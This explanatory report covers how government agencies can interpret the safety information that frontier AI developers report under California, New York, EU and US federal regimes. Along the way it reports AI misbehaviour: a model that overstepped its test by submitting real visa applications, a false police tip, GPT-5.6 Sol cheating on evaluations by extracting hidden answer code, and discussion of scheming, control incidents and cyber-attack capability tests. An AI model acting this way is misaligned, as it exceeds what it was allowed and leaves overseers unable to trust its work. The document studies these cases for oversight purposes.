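# How governments can learn to interpret the safety information that AI developers report

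## What AI developers must report, and to whom

Several governments now require the companies that build the most capable AI models to send public bodies information about how safe those models are. This information comes in documents such as risk assessments, test results and incident reports. An agency that receives one still has to work out what it shows about risk and what, if anything, to do about it. The ability to do this is called interpretive capacity, and most reporting laws provide for it far less fully than for the reporting itself.

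In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 along with a "system card", a long public document on the model's risks. OpenAI reported in it that outside testers from the Alignment Research Center had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown on its own. Anyone can read that finding, but it is harder to judge how reassuring it is, because the tests were preliminary, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and they did not have the final version that OpenAI released. OpenAI disclosed these limits too, but a reader with no background in testing would still struggle to say how much each of them matters.

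A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, as GPT-4 was. Legislators need a more precise definition, and they have mostly relied on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and has more obligations, as *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, explains (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. Both thresholds are rough proxies for danger, but a company can know before training ends whether a model will exceed them.

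A frontier developer knows much more about its model than any regulator does, because its staff chose the training data, ran the tests, saw the runs that failed and decided which results to write up. This information asymmetry exists in every technical industry, but in frontier AI regulators also have less technical skill than developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as leaving companies to design their own risk practices, because they "hold much of the relevant technical expertise", and relying on public bodies to verify what the companies claim. A reporting duty gives regulators more of the facts but does not directly improve their technical skill.

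### The kinds of safety information

The broadest kind of safety information is the safety framework, a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when a model acquires them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, for example, sets levels of capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity and ties safeguards to each level. Under SB 53, every large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website and keep the commitments in it, so the agency can hold the company to a standard that the company wrote itself. Kodama and Chen note that a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

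A model report covers a single model, as GPT-4's system card did. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a shorter one, called a "transparency report", whenever they deploy a new frontier model. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice send the regulator a Model Report, in which they explain why they consider the risks acceptable.

These reports usually include evaluation results. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often something dangerous, and the Alignment Research Center's finding about GPT-4 is an example. Such results depend heavily on the test conditions, so the European Code covers those too. It recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, enough computing power and staff, and, where security allows, a version with few of its usual guardrails. An official who knows that a test met these conditions can rely on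 its result somewhat more.

Developers also assess the risk from internal use, since a company may use a model for its own work long before releasing it. For example, a developer that let an unreleased model write and run code on the network used to train the next one would have to assess whether the model could tamper with the monitoring there. The summaries of these assessments that developers send to California are confidential. The state must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from its public records law. Academics and journalists can help an agency interpret a published framework by analyzing it, but nobody outside can do the same for these summaries.

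Developers also report incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model being tested on filling out a practice copy of a US government form had found the real form on a State Department website when the copy failed to load, and had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. An official reading these facts would still want to know whether this was a badly built test environment or a sign of how the model behaves whenever something blocks its task.

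### The state laws and the European regime

The main duties to report to a public body look like this. Illinois has a related law, discussed below.

| Regime | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| California, SB 53 | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | As above |
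| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | As above |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | European AI Office | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

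California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, but only if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its own developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if nobody is injured, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The visa applications would probably not have qualified under this definition.

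The report can be very short. The law (reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site) requires the state's reporting form to ask for the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards may file an amended report but is not required to.

The urgent 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority suits the incident, which may be a police force or a public safety agency, so the Office of Emergency Services may not be the first to hear of the most dangerous events. The 24-hour and 15-day deadlines both run from when the developer discovers the incident. Another episode that Anthropic disclosed in October was a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October.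 A company with that timeline could still meet a 15-day deadline, because most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew.

All frontier developers must report incidents, but the clause that sets the fine of up to $1 million, as Kodama and Chen quote it, names only large developers. SB 53 also provides a partial check on developers by prohibiting retaliation against staff who work on risk if they tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger.

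New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, but sets a shorter reporting deadline and requires more detailed frameworks. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. According to Ziosi, SB 53 inspired both laws. Members of Congress later sought to replace state rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and named all three laws as targets.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed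 the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not signed it and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

European signatories must also report after the initial notice. They send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause, any patterns the company has seen in monitoring the model after release, and what it has done or recommends doing. EU officials should therefore receive an explanation of the incident, while California officials may receive only a single paragraph.

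### What the agencies must do with the reports

The instructions that lawmakers gave to the recipients show how much interpretation they expected, and California's instructions contain little detail. The Office of Emergency Services "shall review" the incident reports that developers submit, and may review those from members of the public. The section that creates this duty sets no deadline or criteria for the review, and it gives the office no power to demand more detail. The office or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

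The same section requires even less of the office for summaries of internal-use risk. The office must set up a way to receive these summaries and must protect them, but it is required to review only the incident reports, and the annual summary covers only those reports too. The office could therefore comply with this section without anyone there forming a view on what the internal-use assessments show as a whole, even though they concern the models the public knows least about.

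Perhaps this was deliberate. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the text on the state's reporting portal, presents the law as a remedy for inconsistent and insufficient reporting, and says that standardised reporting will give the government and the public "timely and accurate information". On that view, the state gathers the facts first and makes policy later. Ziosi similarly reads the law as a way to generate evidence while the technology is still changing too fast for firm rules. But the same analysis lists the triage of incident information, or sorting it by urgency, among the early design choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. Staff at the office need to understand the reports to make that choice well.

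New York's lawmakers went a little further by requiring the new office in the Department of Financial Services to assess large frontier developers as well as collect their filings, and to publish a report each year.

The European AI Office has the most to do. It can request documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and ultimately restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. These powers are of little use if the office cannot tell a worrying report from a routine one. The Commission seems aware of this problem, because it warns companies outside the Code in its guidelines to expect more requests for information and model access, since the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. A common format is valuable partly because it makes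 reports easier to read.

### The US federal government

Federal reporting began earlier and then lapsed. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training activities, their protections for the model's weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Each quarter a company would have notified the bureau of any training run above that threshold that it was carrying out or planned within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer, and could have followed up. California's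 incident section provides for no such exchange. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect.

The federal government returned to the subject in October 2026 through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had created under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). After Anthropic's disclosures, the Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, and called this a national security duty. The announcement specified neither a way to monitor compliance nor any sanction, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relayed earlier coverage by Axios. Clayton has since said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would handle enforcement against wrongdoing,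 according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, on 15 October, according to the White House account reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. So for now the demand appears to rest on existing law and on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

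At the same meeting, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, was assigned to design the process for giving the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems. The White House established the Force for 120 days, until mid-February 2027. On 3 December its chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the White House accord, a nonbinding agreement with the main developers. One goal, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), is to hire external safety auditors by the end of December.

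The day after the first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a more detailed document. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its central term is "control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that no one instructed, and those actions compromise limits its operator had placed on the task or on human oversight. Actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking do not count. The practices also cover near misses, which fall short of an incident but create a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

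A control incident can occur without anyone being hurt, so the visa applications look like a clear case. Under the voluntary practices, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and share what they learn with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes. This is better material for interpretation than SB 53 guarantees, but developers are free to withhold it. The two systems could eventually be linked, because California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or even a guidance document in place of its own incident rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent.

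A binding federal reporting duty would require an act of Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. On 23 July, a week after the model-sharing company Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by AI agents, they introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports, which the introduced version would require within 72 hours. Its list of reportable events is broader than California's. Loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights would be reportable even if no one was injured, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Fines would reach $1 million per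 violation per day.

The bill would also require far more judgment from the government than any of the state laws. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Licensed private verifiers would assess the largest developers and refer urgent cases, but the department would have to make the finding and defend it.

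The bill has not advanced beyond committee, and its sponsors may no longer agree on it. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations in the areas it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive. She had not released the full text by the end of that month. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Trahan's party won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the prospects of a stricter bill. Any version not passed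 before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

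## What it takes to interpret a safety report

Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after someone in the department had used the developer's test results and incident reports to write a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. That would take interpretive capacity, which is the ability to judge what the information shows about risk and decide what to do about it.

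*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists something close to interpretive capacity among the qualities that a government recipient of reports needs. The paper calls it technical competence, the "ability to understand, analyze, and draw conclusions from the information reported", and lists it separately from information security, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. Interpretive capacity goes slightly further than this definition because it includes deciding what to do about those conclusions. An official could understand a report perfectly and still be unable to say whether it justifies a phone call to the company.

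It is hard to tell whether an official has understood a safety report. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking five abilities. Decision-makers should be able to trace why a conclusion follows from the evidence, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change if some of the evidence proved weaker, raise plausible objections, and describe how the argument would have to change to support the decision. They don't need to master every detail, and may defer to someone else on part of the argument if they know what role that part plays and have good grounds for trusting the person. They should also list what they don't understand and judge whether the decision depends on each item. The researchers devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

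### What an agency can have without it

Collecting safety reports is easily mistaken for interpreting them. An office could receive every quarterly summary of internal-use risk on time, encrypt it and file it where only cleared staff can open it, and still have nobody who could tell the governor whether the risk had risen since last year.

An agency can verify a report without understanding it. Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer put 200 biology questions to its model and that the model answered 120 correctly, as the developer reported. The agency knows the report is true. But if the questions tested textbook recall, and the danger is that the model could help a novice fix a failing laboratory procedure, the agency has learned very little about that danger.

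An agency with the legal power to withdraw a model from the market still needs staff who can interpret the evidence. Without them, it would have to wait for a journalist or a rival company to tell it when to act.

An agency may run its own tests, with its own engineers and computers, and still not know what the results mean. If its engineers report a success rate of 30%, their superiors can trust that number more than one from the developer, and they can order another test, but they still have to decide what the rate implies.

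### The steps, and a worked example

An analyst reading a safety report has to answer roughly six questions, each requiring a different kind of knowledge. Few people will have all of it, which is one reason to think of the ability to interpret reports as belonging to an agency rather than a single official.

| Step | Question | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | What does the report leave out that a reader needs? | The reporting rules, and how developers usually run and record tests |
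| Measurement | What did the test or monitor actually detect? | Test design, and the field concerned, such as network security |
| Uncertainty | How different could the result have been by chance, or under another method? | Statistics |
| Baseline | Is the result unusual? | Earlier results and the conditions behind them |
| Hazard | Who could come to harm, and how? | Likely attackers or accidents, targets and existing defences |
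| Decision | Which of the agency's options does the result favour? | The agency's powers, and the cost of acting wrongly or too late |

An April 2026 result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows how the steps work. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

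The post is fairly complete. It gives the number of attempts, the average number of steps per attempt (22) and the computing budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). The budget matters because the model was still improving when it ran out of tokens, so an attacker with more money might do better. But the post gives no margin of error for the success rate, so an analyst would have to work one out.

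AISI instructed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending that network, it lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore measured whether the model could complete a long attack on an unmonitored network. Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. The model did not complete a second simulation, which was built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so AISI cautions that this failure doesn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems.

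The margin of error takes some arithmetic. Assume that every attempt has the same unknown chance *p* of success and that no attempt affects another. The standard "exact" 95% interval excludes values of *p* so low, or so high, that 3 successes in 10 would be very surprising. At the lower end, 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1−*p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1−*p*)⁹ − 45*p*²(1−*p*)⁸ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.067.

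At the upper end, 3 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

(1−*p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1−*p*)⁹ + 45*p*²(1−*p*)⁸ + 120*p*³(1−*p*)⁷ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.652.

The true success rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and that range applies only to one simulated network at one budget. A hundred more attempts would narrow the range considerably, but they would not measure how well the model does on a different network.

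The comparison with earlier models also needs care. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished in its ten attempts, but a model with a true success rate as high as 31% could plausibly fail ten times in a row. The completion counts alone therefore don't firmly separate the two models. The average number of steps, 22 against 16, is probably more informative because every attempt contributes to it. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The observed success rate had doubled, but if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, a further sign of progress. An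 agency could draw firmer conclusions if it had a baseline built from many such reports.

The width of the interval matters less to the hazard than one might expect, because an attacker may need only one success. At a success rate of 7%, ten attempts would give roughly an even chance of at least one success. At 30%, five attempts would give a chance of 83%. Both figures assume that the attacker can easily try again after a failure and that a failure doesn't alert the victim, which is plausible for a small firm with no security staff but much less so for a bank. AISI made a similar distinction, concluding that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network, but that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

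An official can conclude from this that such attacks are now possible without a skilled human carrying them out. That justifies urging small organisations to fix their basic security, as AISI did, and asking Anthropic who has access to the model. The official cannot conclude that 30% of real attacks would succeed. The result also doesn't justify an emergency order to protect power grids, although it would be a good reason to ask for a test against a defended network.

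### When the scoring rule decides the result

The uncertainty in AISI's success rate came mainly from chance, so more attempts would have reduced it. In another evaluation from 2026, most of the uncertainty came from a decision about scoring, which more attempts would not have settled.

METR, a nonprofit research group, summarises a model's ability at software tasks by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the number does not describe how long the model can keep running.

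In June METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from the same set of runs.

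| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each of these treatments has a flaw. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be false, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, and there were few of those to begin with. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

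The intervals are also easy to misread, because each accounts for chance under a single scoring rule but not for the possibility that the rule is wrong. An official who saw only "11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40" would think the result much more certain than it is. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

METR still reached a conclusion, using the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It believed that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art at software and research tasks, and that it fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own framework. Earlier results help an analyst to check this. METR had put the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged it to be on trend. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure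 it*, 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would have been a startling jump, and the other benchmark scores gave no sign of one. But some of this evidence came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

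Which figure an official should use depends on the decision. To judge whether the model could take over AI research, the official should probably start with the lowest estimate, since faked research results are useless. To judge whether a company can safely let the model work unsupervised on the company's own network, the official should look at how often the model cheats, and the time horizon is almost irrelevant.

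METR also found the cheating partly reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly open, OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI had told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A bad finding can therefore count in a developer's favour if it shows that the developer is monitoring for misbehaviour.

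### Counting incidents

The same problem arises in incident reports. Suppose developers A and B each run a million AI agent tasks in a year. A monitors all of them and reports 40 incidents. B monitors a random 5% and reports 4. An official who ranks the companies by the number of reports would commend B and inspect A, even though B's sample suggests it had about 80 incidents in total, twice as many as A.

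That would probably be a mistake. B looked at one task in twenty, so its 4 incidents suggest about 80 in all, twice as many as A had. Judging from these numbers, B has the worse record, even though its report is shorter.

The estimate of 80 is rough, because 4 is a small count. If B had had 40 incidents, like A, a 5% sample would have caught 2 on average, and 4 or more about one time in seven. So the official should ask B to monitor more of its tasks rather than accuse it of being twice as dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the two monitors are equally good at spotting incidents, that the companies mean the same thing by "incident", and that B chose its 5% at random. If B had monitored only its riskiest tasks, multiplying by 20 would exaggerate its total, perhaps by a lot.

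To make these corrections, an official needs to know how much each company monitored and by what methods. SB 53 requires California's reporting form to ask for four things, and neither of these is among them. An analyst who understood monitoring would notice the gap and request the information, but others might rank the companies by their totals.

### Safety cases

A safety case is harder to interpret than an evaluation result or an incident report, because it contains a whole argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Developers typically prepare one before a major decision, and the nuclear and aviation industries have long used them. Readers have to draw their own conclusions from a test result, but a safety case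 comes with a conclusion, and they have to check whether any part of the argument for it fails.

Google DeepMind published a safety case with a simple structure for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and its tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet these requirements.

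Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside the company. They worked mainly from public documents, and their review shows that a reader can find problems in a safety case without running any tests. Before they reached the evidence, they found that the safety case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the document to make any decisions or had written it purely as research.

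They then looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. This is a strong objection to the claim that only a very stealthy system could do severe damage. Their other main example, a bad software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion the reviewers had set as the financial threshold for severe harm.

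For the tests, they asked whether the tasks were a fair stand-in for the ability being tested, whether the model had clearly done badly at them, and whether doing badly there meant that it would also fail in real use. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weak support to the more important claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment. A reader who looked only at the test scores would have missed this difference.

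The review took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them, the reviewers knew safety engineering, machine learning, AI evaluation and governance. Their judgment is not definitive, because they set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of those who write safety cases, and they had little contact with the company. They also stress that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

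Long arguments create another difficulty, because doubts about their parts accumulate. An official who finds each part of a safety case fairly convincing may still be wrong to accept the whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks, whose conclusion held only if all seven of its components did. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). In another of the paper's examples, which uses made-up numbers, confidence of between 60% and 90% in each of seven components gives only 17% confidence in the conclusion. This method assumes that the doubts are independent, and it can be too pessimistic, particularly where several separate arguments support the same claim.

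There is plenty of advice but little direct evidence on how officials without technical training read safety reports. The 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues recommends giving senior officials a visual summary that shows separately how good the evidence is, how sound the argument is, how far experts agree and how confident the assessors are. It also recommends stating the chance that harm will happen rather than the chance that it won't. This reasoning comes from medicine, where patients accept a drug more readily when told that 90% of people have no side effects than when told that 10% do. An official might similarly find a 90% chance of safety more comforting than a 10% chance of disaster. The paper proposes testing such summaries on readers in randomised trials but does not run any.

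Experienced practitioners don't agree on the best format either. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who work with such documents, 17 of whom had used formal diagrams or notation to present an argument. Many liked them, but four had complaints, including one who thought the notation distracted from the reasoning. Officials may well find it distracting too, but the study did not include any.

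The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case warn that having such a document does not ensure that the people relying on it understand the risks. Barrett and colleagues add in their 2026 paper on understanding that developers increasingly use AI to write these documents, which can then look coherent even if no human has thought the argument through. Both works and the 2025 paper come from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, so they do not independently confirm one another. None of them describes giving government officials a frontier AI safety case and checking what they understood.

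## The case for expertise inside the agency

An agency that cannot interpret safety reports could hire people who can. It could also rely on outsiders, such as the developer, a private auditor, or the researchers and journalists who read what developers publish. The case for hiring is that an agency needs some expertise of its own before it can use outsiders well. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

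1. Safety reports need interpretation before an agency can act on them.
2. A developer's interests shape its own interpretation.
3. An agency that buys interpretation from someone else must be able to judge what it is buying.
4. The agency cannot lawfully or sensibly hand some decisions to anyone else.
5. The agency therefore needs expertise of its own.

People with quite different aims also support in-house expertise. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes, who both work for the AI company Norm Ai, urge agencies to hire AI researchers and software engineers, mainly so that officials grow comfortable changing rules that get in the way of AI.

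### Whether reports need an interpreter

If a law attaches an automatic consequence to a number, as drink-driving laws do, officials can enforce it without interpreting the number, but experts are still needed earlier, to write the rule. Suppose a law banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed or failed depending on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. Someone would have to choose the scoring rule, and that choice requires the same expertise as interpreting the result.

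Agencies may need less in-house expertise as the field matures. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared how nine high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, audit their products and security. In several, including aviation and medical software, public bodies learned from continued access to company information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and gradually let private auditors do more of the work. Frontier AI has few settled standards so far, so agencies still need their own experts.

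### How a developer's interests shape its reports

A developer can slant a report without writing anything false. Suppose 12 of 40 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and 8 of 40 complete it without the model. The developer can truthfully write that it found no statistically significant effect. It can also truthfully write that the success rate rose by half and that the study was too small to rule out a doubling. A developer that wants to release the model will probably prefer the first version.

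Some developers have volunteered unflattering information. OpenAI told METR about misbehaviour inside the company, and Anthropic reported its model's visa applications to the government. A company that expects to deal with the same officials for years has good reason to be candid. But officials need to be able to evaluate a company's claims to tell whether it is candid or only sounds candid.

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) analyses how regulators obtain information from companies. Companies know that what they reveal will affect the rules, so they reveal it selectively. A regulator can do its own research, compel disclosure, or persuade companies to volunteer information. It can compel disclosure effectively only if it knows what to ask for. Persuasion works best when companies' interests diverge. An industry as a whole may benefit from keeping quiet about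 a hazard, but a company that has already solved the problem would gain from a strict rule that burdens its rivals. For instance, a developer that monitors all its AI agents might tell an agency how little its competitors monitor theirs. The agency would then have to judge whether the hazard was real or the developer was just promoting itself.

Companies can also overwhelm a regulator with information. Information capture, in the broad sense, occurs when a regulator depends on the companies it regulates to supply or interpret information, which lets those companies steer its decisions. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner described a version that works through excess detail. When a US agency writes a rule, it has to answer every significant comment or risk losing in court. Companies pay no fee for long or difficult comments,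 so they have every reason to raise each technical point they can. Groups with less money can't keep up and drop out. The agency is left with an enormous record that only the industry can follow, and starts to settle questions on the industry's terms.

Wagner's mechanism depends on a duty to respond, and California has no such duty when it receives a summary of internal-use risk. Excess detail would more likely lead the state to neglect the summary. Suppose five developers each send 400 pages a quarter to an office with two analysts, each of whom can read 50 pages closely in a day. Together the analysts would need 20 working days to read everything, about a third of the quarter. If they knew which 30 pages of each filing mattered, they could read those in a day and a half and spend the rest of the time asking questions.

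The political scientist Nolan McCarty, in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014), used a formal model to show why even an honest agency may defer to a company. A stripped-down version with invented numbers gives the idea. The best rule depends on a technical fact that the company knows. If the agency guesses, its rule will typically miss its target by a distance *σ*. If it takes the company's advice, the rule will miss by *b*, the gap between what the company wants and what the agency wants. Let *c* be the chance that the agency can discover the fact by itself, and let the damage from a bad rule grow with the square of the miss. The agency's expected loss is then

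(1 − *c*) × min(*b*², *σ*²).

With *σ* = 10 and *b* = 6, the expected loss is 36 from following the company and 100 from guessing, so a sensible official follows the company whenever the agency can't find the answer. If *c*, the agency's chance of finding it, is 0.2, the official defers 80% of the time and the overall expected loss is 28.8. Raising *c* to 0.7 cuts the loss to 10.8. Complexity makes guessing riskier and the answer harder for the agency to find, so officials defer to the company more often, even if they are honest and diligent. In McCarty's account, legislators who foresee this may prefer to leave a complex industry alone rather than create an agency that will defer to it.

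Partial expertise may be quite valuable, although the simple version assumes that the agency either knows the fact or doesn't. An official who can't discover the fact may still be able to tell that the company's advice is implausible, and a company that expects officials to question its advice has less room to exaggerate.

### Buying interpretation from third-party assessors

People often buy expert judgment that they don't have. A patient who can't operate can still choose a surgeon by relying on licences, reputation, second opinions and the surgeon's results. An agency could do the same with third-party assessors, which are organisations independent of both the developer and the government that test models or audit safety practices. Good assessors see models from several developers and can specialise in one kind of danger. On this view, the agency needs to be a sensible customer but doesn't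 have to understand what it buys.

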